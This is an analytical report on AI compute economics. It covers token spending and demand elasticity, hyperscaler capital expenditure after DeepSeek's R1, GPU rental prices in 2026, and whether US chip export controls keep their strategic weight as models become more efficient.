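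Another view is that new uses take time to build. A company has to find a suitable task, connect the model to its records, test the results and train its staff. Ramp's data offer some support for this view. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Engineering still accounted for 72 percent, but its spending had fallen from its summer peak. Kharazian doubts that customer support alone can replace the growth that engineering once provided, partly because support work can use cheaper and faster models.

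Employees' time may be a tighter limit. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock without supervision would use tokens more evenly across the week.

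This is compatible with OpenRouter's finding that agents now send 79 percent of its tokens. OpenRouter's label describes how an access key behaves, and a person may still be closely supervising the agent. An engineer who starts an agent can generate millions of tokens in a morning. But if each agent needs someone to set its task and check its work, the number of tasks depends on staff hours as well as price. Cheaper tokens would then mainly let people use more tokens per task, until agents need less supervision.

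The fixed-budget explanation fits the autumn's figures best. But two months is too short for most companies to build much that is new, so the figures don't establish that the long-run elasticity is one. The large customers who used more Terra and Luna after the offer ended, and the growth of customer support, suggest that the long-run response is stronger than the immediate one. Neither example is large enough to show that the long-run elasticity will exceed one across the market.

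### From tokens and dollars to compute

OpenRouter's 52-fold rise in paid tokens overstates the growth in compute. Many of the new tokens were cached, which take much less work to process, and others came from open-weight models that may need fewer operations per token. Spending allows a rough estimate. What buyers spend equals the compute they use, multiplied by the cost of that compute and the seller's markup. It follows that

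growth in compute = growth in spending / (growth in the cost of compute × growth in the markup)

Tunguz reports that GPU rents at specialised cloud companies rose by 48 percent over the past year. If sellers' costs rose as much and their ratio of price to cost stayed the same, an 8.4-fold rise in spending would buy 5.7 times as much compute. If the price war halved that ratio, it would buy about 11 times as much. Compute per token would have fallen by 89 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second. These are illustrations, because sellers do not publish their markups and many have long contracts at older rents. But compute use on OpenRouter probably rose several-fold, far less than the 52-fold rise in tokens.

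Whether compute use stalled along with spending in October and November depends on why prices fell. If each token needed less compute, then compute use was about as flat as spending. If sellers accepted lower margins on the same models, compute use grew as fast as token use, which rose 39 percent in OpenRouter's four-week comparison. SnipVote reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices roughly in half, and a price cut on an existing model need not mean fewer operations per token. But the first explanation has some support too, because customers were still moving to open-weight models. Both explanations are probably partly right, in which case compute use kept rising while spending did not.

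A developer's revenue is also a poor guide to its compute use. Anthropic's 13.6-fold revenue growth could reflect more compute, a larger share of sales from expensive models, or higher margins. These figures also exclude the compute that developers use to train models and run free products.

Even a reliable figure for total compute would not show that efficiency caused its growth. The short-run estimates suggest that if January's models and products had stayed the same and only become cheaper to run, their users would have needed less compute within a few weeks. Total compute seems to have risen because companies found more to do with better models. Some of those models were better because algorithms had improved, so efficiency may have raised compute use indirectly. The data from OpenRouter, Ramp and Google do not separate the gains from better algorithms from those due to larger training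 budgets.

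## What happened to spending on AI hardware after DeepSeek?

The four largest American cloud and AI companies expect to spend nearly three times as much on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026 as they did in 2024. In January 2025, investors had sold chip shares because they feared that efficient models would need less hardware. It is much less clear that efficiency caused the increase in spending. Companies had announced much of their 2025 spending before the sell-off, and chips became scarce only a year later, when the use of coding agents grew rapidly.

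### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also saved compute by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, and by having the chips calculate while they exchanged data.

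According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training cost comes to $5.576 million.

Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training the V3 base model further with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model it was meant to rival. It scored slightly below o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.7 percent) and far below it on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0 percent).

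The $5.576 million covers only the chips for V3's final training run. It excludes salaries, earlier research and the smaller experiments DeepSeek used to choose a design. NBC Washington quoted an outside guess of at least $50 million for the whole project, on the grounds that developers usually need many runs before a model works well.

Some people also doubted that DeepSeek had so few chips. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly acquired 50,000 of Nvidia's better H100s (Kahn 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Even if he was right, the reported training cost could be accurate, since 50,000 chips supply 2.788 million chip-hours in less than three days. But with that many chips, DeepSeek could have done far more research beforehand than its published figure suggests.

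On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 percent. Warrick, Karaahmetovic and Kanowsly (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, called it the largest one-day loss of market value by any company. According to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, energy companies lost more than $40 billion the same day because investors expected data centres to need less electricity.

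### The predictions made that week

Nadella wrote on LinkedIn that Monday, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible (Fortune, 2025). His prediction was about use rather than compute. He also had a reason to reassure shareholders, because Microsoft had committed tens of billions of dollars to data centres.

Others made the stronger claim that total compute would rise. The economist Nouriel Roubini told Axios that the breakthrough would "massively increase demand for AI compute". Kahn suggested this could happen because the cost of running models had stopped large organisations from finding profitable uses for them, and cheaper models would remove that obstacle. He also expected reasoning models to add to demand.

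By contrast, the investment firm Raymond James thought DeepSeek's methods could reduce the need for large GPU clusters, according to Kaohoon International's *DeepSeek Sparks Selloff, Analysts Split on AI's Future*. Jefferies, an investment bank, said companies could either keep buying more computing power or focus on efficiency, which might lower AI capital expenditure in 2026. J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* predicted that efficient models would put downward pressure on spending, but left open whether wider adoption would offset it.

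Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, also expected the industry to use all the chips it could get, but for a different reason. They wrote that even if DeepSeek had made a given level of performance ten times cheaper, the cost of developing models was rising about tenfold every year anyway. On this view, a tenfold efficiency gain offsets about a year of growth. Bernstein's prediction would therefore hold even if efficiency reduced demand somewhat, whereas Roubini's requires cheaper AI to create the extra demand.

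### Spending since 2024

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from their quarterly results. Their combined total passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rates and forecasts he reports imply the other figures here:

| Period | Combined capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2024 | $63 billion |
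| Third quarter of 2025 | $114 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $133 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | $205–225 billion |

The four companies forecast spending of $720 to $740 billion for the whole of 2026, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bringing the total to as much as $828 billion. Spending therefore rose in 2026, although Jefferies had considered a cut possible. The four companies' combined forecast fell slightly in October, but only because Microsoft lowered its own by $5 billion after suppliers delivered late.

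Nvidia's sales grew at a similar pace. On November 17, 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93 percent of that revenue came from data centres.

These figures are in dollars, and some of the spending has little to do with AI chips. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division. Google put about 35 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure into data centres and the rest into servers and networking equipment. Prices also rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their year-earlier levels in early 2026, and that server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen.

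How much more compute the companies bought depends on whether the price of an operation rose or fell. Suppose spending on AI servers rose by 84 percent in a year, as the four companies' total did. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as many operations as the year before, in line with the earlier trend in chip prices, the companies bought 2.6 times as much compute. If the memory shortage instead made each operation 25 percent more expensive, they bought less than 50 percent more.

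Installed compute, the total capacity of chips in service, almost certainly grew in either case. Google expects its servers to last six years, so most of those it bought in 2024 and 2025 should still be running. The total rises as long as companies add more capacity than they retire, so it could keep rising for some time after annual purchases start to fall.

Electricity use has also kept rising. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In November 2026 it projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which implies growth of about 16 percent a year, with AI facilities responsible for around three quarters of the increase. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth, so electricity use through 2030 may depend more on how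 much the industry can build than on demand for computing.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

The spending plans for 2025 are poor evidence that cheaper AI raised demand for compute, because many of them were made before the sell-off in Nvidia's shares. Fortune reported on the day of the sell-off that Meta and Microsoft had each committed to spending at least $65 billion that year. A week earlier, a consortium had announced plans to invest $500 billion in AI data centres, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

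Meta's case is less clear-cut because it announced its plan after R1 had come out, on the Friday before the sell-off. The figure was almost $10 billion higher than the market had expected, which UBS took as a sign that the big companies' commitments were intact. Meta evidently did not see R1 as a reason to cut back, but a company is unlikely to draw up a $65 billion budget within days of a competitor's release. The timing rules out DeepSeek's breakthrough as the main cause of the 2025 budgets, but not efficiency gains in general, since algorithms had been improving for years before DeepSeek and Meta and Microsoft may have expected further gains when they made their plans.

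The companies knew about DeepSeek when they set their 2026 budgets, and they raised those budgets from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. By then they had other reasons to spend more. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand early in the year to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its coding agent Claude Code, to image and video generation, and to open-weight models. It estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in a single quarter.

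Open-weight models are the closest link to DeepSeek, which had published V3's parameters for anyone to download. SemiAnalysis counts the rapid adoption of such models among the first signs of rising demand for compute in late 2025. The hardware vendor Introl, however, argues in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that DeepSeek and similar models reduced the need for compute, because organisations could adapt an existing model instead of training their own from scratch. Both effects probably occurred, since a free model saves its users the cost of training but also lets more people run a model.

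Competition is another reason to spend. Amazon told investors that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. A company that thinks this way may buy chips mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival with more chips, and it would have that fear even if algorithms had stopped improving.

The companies could also spend far more than their current AI sales justified, because their older businesses produced so much cash. The four companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Firms that rent out GPUs rely more on borrowing, and lenders have become more cautious. *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* ("The Jevons paradox fails"; 资本记事, 2026) reports that some lenders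 have cut the share of a purchase they will finance from 80 to 50 percent. If easy finance was an important cause of the boom, spending should slow as credit tightens, even while algorithms continue to improve.

Much of this spending is a bet on later demand. At the end of September 2026, Google had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for the year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that expects AI to soon do such work has reason to order chips now, and this year's fall in token prices matters little to its decision.

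All of these causes operated at once, and we cannot tell from total spending how much each contributed. Suppose algorithms became ten times as efficient between 2024 and 2026, roughly what Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply, and the price of compute stayed the same. If the elasticity of demand for AI services was 1.2, efficiency alone would have raised spending by 58 percent, and the other causes would have raised it by a further 84 percent. If the elasticity was 0.8, efficiency would have cut spending by 37 percent, and the other causes would have raised it 4.6-fold. Both combinations produce the 2.9-fold increase that occurred. Roubini and Bernstein therefore both look right so far, although only Roubini's prediction depended on a Jevons effect.

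### How developers use what they save

Some developers describe what they do with their savings, which is more direct evidence than the totals. DeepSeek first tried R1's training method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older chips. The results were promising, so it then trained a model more than twenty times as large. This is a small example of the "performance effect" that Epoch AI described, in which a method that works well makes a bigger run worth paying for.

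In October 2026, Meta told investors that its AI system Muse needed a lot of compute to run. It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and said this would let Muse turn a profit once its revenue had grown. At the same time, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. If the gain comes from better software, Muse will need less compute unless its use grows more than tenfold. The higher forecast suggests that Meta expects that much growth, or that it has other work for the chips, such as training.

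AI developers have also become heavy users of their own models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Hardly any company would have paid that much for a researcher's software before agents could do useful research work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March.

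This is consistent with a Jevons effect, but OpenAI's researchers may use more AI simply because the agents have improved. The amounts are also relatively small. A thousand researchers at the median rate would use $600 million of AI a year, less than 0.1 percent of the four companies' capital expenditure. List prices overstate what this use costs OpenAI, but a few researchers may use far more than the median. The estimate also excludes the compute needed to run the experiments, which is probably much greater than the compute used by the agents that set them up.

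### Chip rents as a measure of scarcity

Rental prices for AI chips respond to demand faster than capital expenditure does, because the supply of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. If greater efficiency had quickly pushed demand above supply, rental prices should have risen in 2025.

Introl reports that H100 rents had fallen by 64 percent by December. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers, gives a low of $1.70 an hour for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, less than the $2 that DeepSeek had assumed for the weaker H800. Low rents don't mean that total compute was falling, because companies were adding chips rapidly and many expected Nvidia's new Blackwell generation to make H100s much less valuable.

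H100 rents began rising at the end of the year, and by March 2026 one-year contracts had reached $2.35 per GPU-hour, almost 40 percent above their low. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 older chips, half had sold out completely. Customers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before late summer. Supply problems made the shortage worse, because some operators delayed or abandoned projects when server prices jumped.

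SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage to a shift in the demand curve, not to cheaper tokens. It called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" because users were getting several times as much value from AI tools as they paid for them. If demand was inelastic, better algorithms alone would have eased the shortage, but agents created new demand faster than efficiency could offset it. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, since it sells rental data and helps AI developers find chips. Still, its account fits the timing better than a delayed reaction to DeepSeek would.

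In the autumn, rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 48 percent from their late-August level while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million, according to 资本记事. A company renting a B200 at the new price would have to sell almost 2.9 times as many tokens per hour for its revenue to cover the same share of the rent. Better algorithms and a larger share of cached text could supply some of that increase, but the rest would come out of the company's margin.

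Then rents began to fall. An index from Ornn, which records actual rental transactions, had dropped for three kinds of chip by November 23, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a repost of a story from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. The peaks in this table are calculated from the percentage falls it gives:

| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Rent on November 23 | Fall |
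|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

The same story covers a note SemiAnalysis sent its clients that week. SpaceX, now one of the largest owners of GPUs for rent, had cut its hourly price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay. Small customers had been paying extra because they could not find chips elsewhere, and most of that premium is now gone.

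The note also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, about 23 percent below the November market rate.

Musk disputed that lower prices meant weaker demand. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some larger, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive. He also said that Anthropic would very probably rent more from SpaceX and that Google wanted to.

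凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives had told analysts earlier in November that the arrangement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. A lot of money depends on who is right, because Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity. Six months of those payments would exceed Anthropic's entire revenue for the first half of 2026. From early 2027, the contract allows cancellation on 90 days' notice.

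Rents may have fallen because demand weakened. Companies' spending on tokens had stalled in the autumn, though by mid-November Ramp's figures showed it growing again, by 12 percent. Supply could also explain the fall. SpaceX plans to install large numbers of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027 and has an incentive to lease out its current ones first. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up capacity for American developers. Anthropic may be giving up the H200s because it can get newer chips, so its total compute could still be growing.

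So far the decline has been short and has followed a steep rise. If 资本记事's figure is right, a B200 still cost at least a third more to rent in late November than it had in late August.

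## Do chip chokepoints keep their strategic weight when models need less compute?

Control over advanced chips remains useful to governments as models become more efficient, but for fewer purposes than its supporters suggested in early 2025. It can keep a rival country some distance behind the best models and give governments leverage over the companies that build them, but it cannot keep a rival below a fixed level of performance for long.

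### The case for controls after DeepSeek

When DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, some commentators concluded that American export controls on chips had failed. Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the American research institute RAND at the time, and Sihao Huang disagreed in an essay published within days. They expected a performance effect, in which companies with more chips use DeepSeek's methods to build better models. Export controls would still matter because they affect who has more chips.

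Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that developers spend all the savings from greater efficiency on smarter models. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from export controls. He estimated that efficiency improves perhaps fourfold a year and thought DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on this trend. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

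The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same gasoline, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That is true only if people then drove more than ten times as far, so the analogy assumes a Jevons effect. Heim and Huang's argument doesn't depend on one, because it concerns who has more compute, not how much the world uses.

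Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* extends the argument from building models to running them. If AI systems take on the work of employees, compute determines how many systems a country can run. It also affects how good each system is, because reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer.

### A tenfold gain on both sides

Suppose country A has a million chips and country B has 100,000 of the same kind. Both then adopt a method that gets ten times as much out of every chip. The table measures effective compute in units of what one chip could do under the old method:

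| | Chips | Effective compute before | Effective compute after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Country B | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A still has ten times as much compute as B. If the two compete directly, for example by attacking and defending the same computer networks, B is as far behind as before. But B can now train any model that A could train before. If A's old models were good enough to help design a weapon, B's new ones can be too. So the controls still help A stay ahead of B, but they no longer keep B from reaching the level of A's old models.

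The same ratio also implies a delay. If A starts with R times as much effective compute as B, and B's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, B reaches A's starting level after

delay = log(R) / log(g) years

According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, B needs 27 months to make up a tenfold gap, even without getting another chip. At Amodei's fourfold a year, it needs 20 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the delay from controls, although the compute ratio stays the same. If B also doubles its stock of chips every year, the delay at RAND's rate falls to 16 months. Controls can lengthen the delay by widening the initial gap or slowing the growth of B's stock.

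The real gap is smaller than tenfold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States has about six times as much installed compute as Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. That gives Chinese firms about one seventh of the combined total.

### What one more chip is worth

When controls cap a country's supply of chips, each chip it cannot buy costs it whatever that chip would have earned there. Greater efficiency raises this cost only if demand for AI services is elastic. Suppose country B cannot get more than its 100,000 chips, and one more would be worth $20,000 a year. Denying it another 1,000 then costs it about $20 million a year. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the fixed-supply formula gives these values:

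| Elasticity of demand | Value of one more chip per year | Annual cost of being denied 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| 1 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 2 | $63,000 | $63 million |

As with chip rents, greater efficiency eases the shortage if demand is inelastic and worsens it if demand is elastic.

The spending figures from autumn 2026 suggest an elasticity of about one, and short-run estimates for the whole market are lower. So efficiency alone has probably not made denial more harmful, at least in the short run. Better models have made it more harmful by increasing demand for AI at any given price. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute could become at least ten times as expensive because AI systems would find uses for it valuable enough to price out activities like generating short videos. If Patel is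 right, a missing chip would cost country B at least ten times as much, but mostly because AI had become more capable.

A government that is short of chips can also decide who gets them. If it gives its weapons laboratories the first 5,000, the shortage falls on consumer apps and advertising. Denying the country chips may then do a lot of commercial harm but almost no military harm.

### Relative compute and other suppliers

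A chokepoint can matter without a Jevons effect. Suppose that after the tenfold gain both countries switch off half their chips because their people already have as much AI as they want. Total compute has halved, but A can still put ten times as much compute as B into any contest between them. This lead matters only if extra compute still brings an advantage in something the two countries compete over. If the task is to inspect each day's satellite images and both countries can inspect all of them, A gains nothing from its extra compute.

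A Jevons effect is not enough to preserve a chokepoint's strategic weight either, because other suppliers may meet the new demand. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia supplied 55 percent of China's AI chips in 2025. Suppose China bought a million chips that year, and cheaper AI raises its purchases to 10 million a year by 2030, of which Chinese companies make 9.5 million. Despite the growth in total compute, an American cut-off would remove only 5 percent of China's supply in 2030, compared with 55 percent in 2025.

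### Scarcity and efficiency

Critics of export controls argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which partly undermines the controls. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, accepts that they forced DeepSeek's team to look for ways to get the most from its hardware. Similar work continues on Chinese chips. Clark's *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a benchmark from a research institute in Shenzhen that makes it easier to use AI to write faster low-level code for Huawei's Ascend chips.

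RAND replies that companies with plenty of chips also work on efficiency, and that a shortage leaves fewer chips for the experiments that produce new methods. It adds that if scarcity led to better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This last point doesn't answer the objection, because scarcity could make a developer more efficient than it would otherwise have been without making it the best in the world. The leading companies also had money for talented researchers as well as for chips.

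Chip scarcity would have to make Chinese methods six times as efficient as American ones to cancel a sixfold disadvantage in chips, and Chinese developers would have to keep those methods to themselves. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American rivals could adopt them.

DeepSeek was not a good test of severe scarcity. Amodei guessed that the 50,000 chips it reportedly had were within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. RAND points out that DeepSeek bought its first 10,000 advanced chips before the controls began. Even so, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's main problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. Heim and Huang also quote him as saying that DeepSeek needed four times as much compute as its best foreign competitors to get the same results. They call this a compute disadvantage, but Liang was describing less efficient methods,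 and DeepSeek's later models suggest that the efficiency gap has since narrowed.

### Publication and distillation

Chip controls do not stop ideas from spreading. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, argued that the method behind reasoning models was fairly simple and that good researchers anywhere could discover it. Distillation helps developers who are behind even more, because training on a better model's answers gives them some of the benefit of the compute that went into that model. Ball thought DeepSeek had very likely trained on OpenAI's outputs, since V3's answers often identified it as an OpenAI model.

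He concluded that controls could deny China the computing capacity to serve AI to very large numbers of people, which he saw as the source of both economic and military benefits. He thought they were never likely to stop a single Chinese company from matching a particular benchmark score. This is a much weaker claim than Amodei's, who expected well-enforced controls to determine whether China had the most powerful models at all.

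American companies are now trying to stop distillation as well. In late November 2026, Parekh wrote that Chinese developers had relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and American AI companies had acted against all three that month. He estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind until then, and expects the lag to grow to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit.

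For a sixfold gap, the delay formula gives a lag of 12 months if China's stock of chips doubles every year and 21 months if it stays the same. The actual lag has been much shorter. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, and American developers also divide their compute among more projects and customers. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the loss of chips contributed, because the campaign against distillation intensified at the same time.

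### Smuggled and rented chips

Amodei accepted that smugglers could get tens of thousands of chips into China. But he thought that hiding even $10 billion of trade would be hard, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

Smuggling seems to have reached about that scale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is enough power for about 1.2 million H100s in a cluster. They also use public customs data to trace at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Taiwan records a server's destination and China records its origin, so when a Taiwanese server goes through Malaysia, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Some of this trade is in ordinary servers, which are legal, but the units from Malaysia and Indonesia cost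 $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests AI systems. Amodei was right that trade on this scale is hard to hide, but governments did not stop it.

Other Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that these supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. They also cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the first million is about 30 percent of the total, Chinese firms already have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. By that count, China has the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to deny it, though the United States has several times more.

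In November, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical chip shipments (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

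Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

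These are expectations, and companies like to warn investors early about anything that could slow their growth. Still, Tencent's statement is good evidence that efficiency has not removed the need for compute at a company trying to keep up with the best models, because Tencent would have no reason to expect a delay if better algorithms could make up for the lost chips. Alibaba expects the problem to be temporary, with slower cloud growth over the coming year and a return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

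The rule leaves some gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company might rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve customers but a poor way to train a large model.

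### China's own chips

American licensing policy had been moving the other way until November. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The Federal Register text (2026) required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the product and that making more for China would not use factory capacity needed for American customers. When chips are scarce, a sale to China may leave an American buyer without chips.

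Few of the chips seem likely to arrive, partly by China's choice. Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 to China even though it holds some licences. Before that, Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to Kok and colleagues. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips equalled more than half of the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. Beijing has been urging companies to buy domestic chips, and it was apparently willing to prolong the shortage to give Chinese chip makers more customers.

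China's chip makers have improved a lot since early 2025, when RAND dismissed Huawei as uncompetitive. RAND noted that Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei is now central to China's AI plans, and in September Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new chip the most powerful in China. The main difficulty is making enough chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that the effect of the November rule will depend on domestic capacity and on how strictly American officials enforce it.

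Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. In one, Washington makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute from big American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rented and smuggled chips and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
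|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. But its opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that it would make China's chip industry grow faster. If they are right, and production grows quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under a deal, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead before 2030 but left China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. A deal would also leave some of China's compute in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could order those companies to cut off access in a crisis.

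It is far from certain that the controls drive Chinese production. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s suggests it would support domestic chips under either policy. The four largest American cloud companies also spend so much that a large gap with Chinese companies would exist even without controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, as Liang's remark about the embargo suggests, but probably not enough to match their American rivals.

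### Slowing a rival, limiting deployment and supervising developers

Whether chip controls are worthwhile depends on what a government wants from them. If the aim is to slow a rival state, they delay it by months. At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, doubling the American lead in compute from six to twelve times adds about eight months to the delay if China's stock of chips stays the same, and about five months if that stock doubles every year.

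Rhodium Group describes a dispute over how much such a delay matters. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and that whoever develops such AI first could gain a lasting lead. If so, a few months could decide the outcome. Huang and his allies see AI that improves AI as part of normal progress, in which case the lost sales matter more than a few months' delay. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress so much that efficiency improves a hundredfold a year, even a tenfold advantage in chips amounts to a lead of only six months, though the leader could do a great deal in that time.

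Chip controls might also limit how widely a rival can use AI. Heim and Huang considered this one of the controls' main effects, because AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for users. They wrote that a chip shortage could hold back mass surveillance, for example, but expected it to affect single-user applications less.

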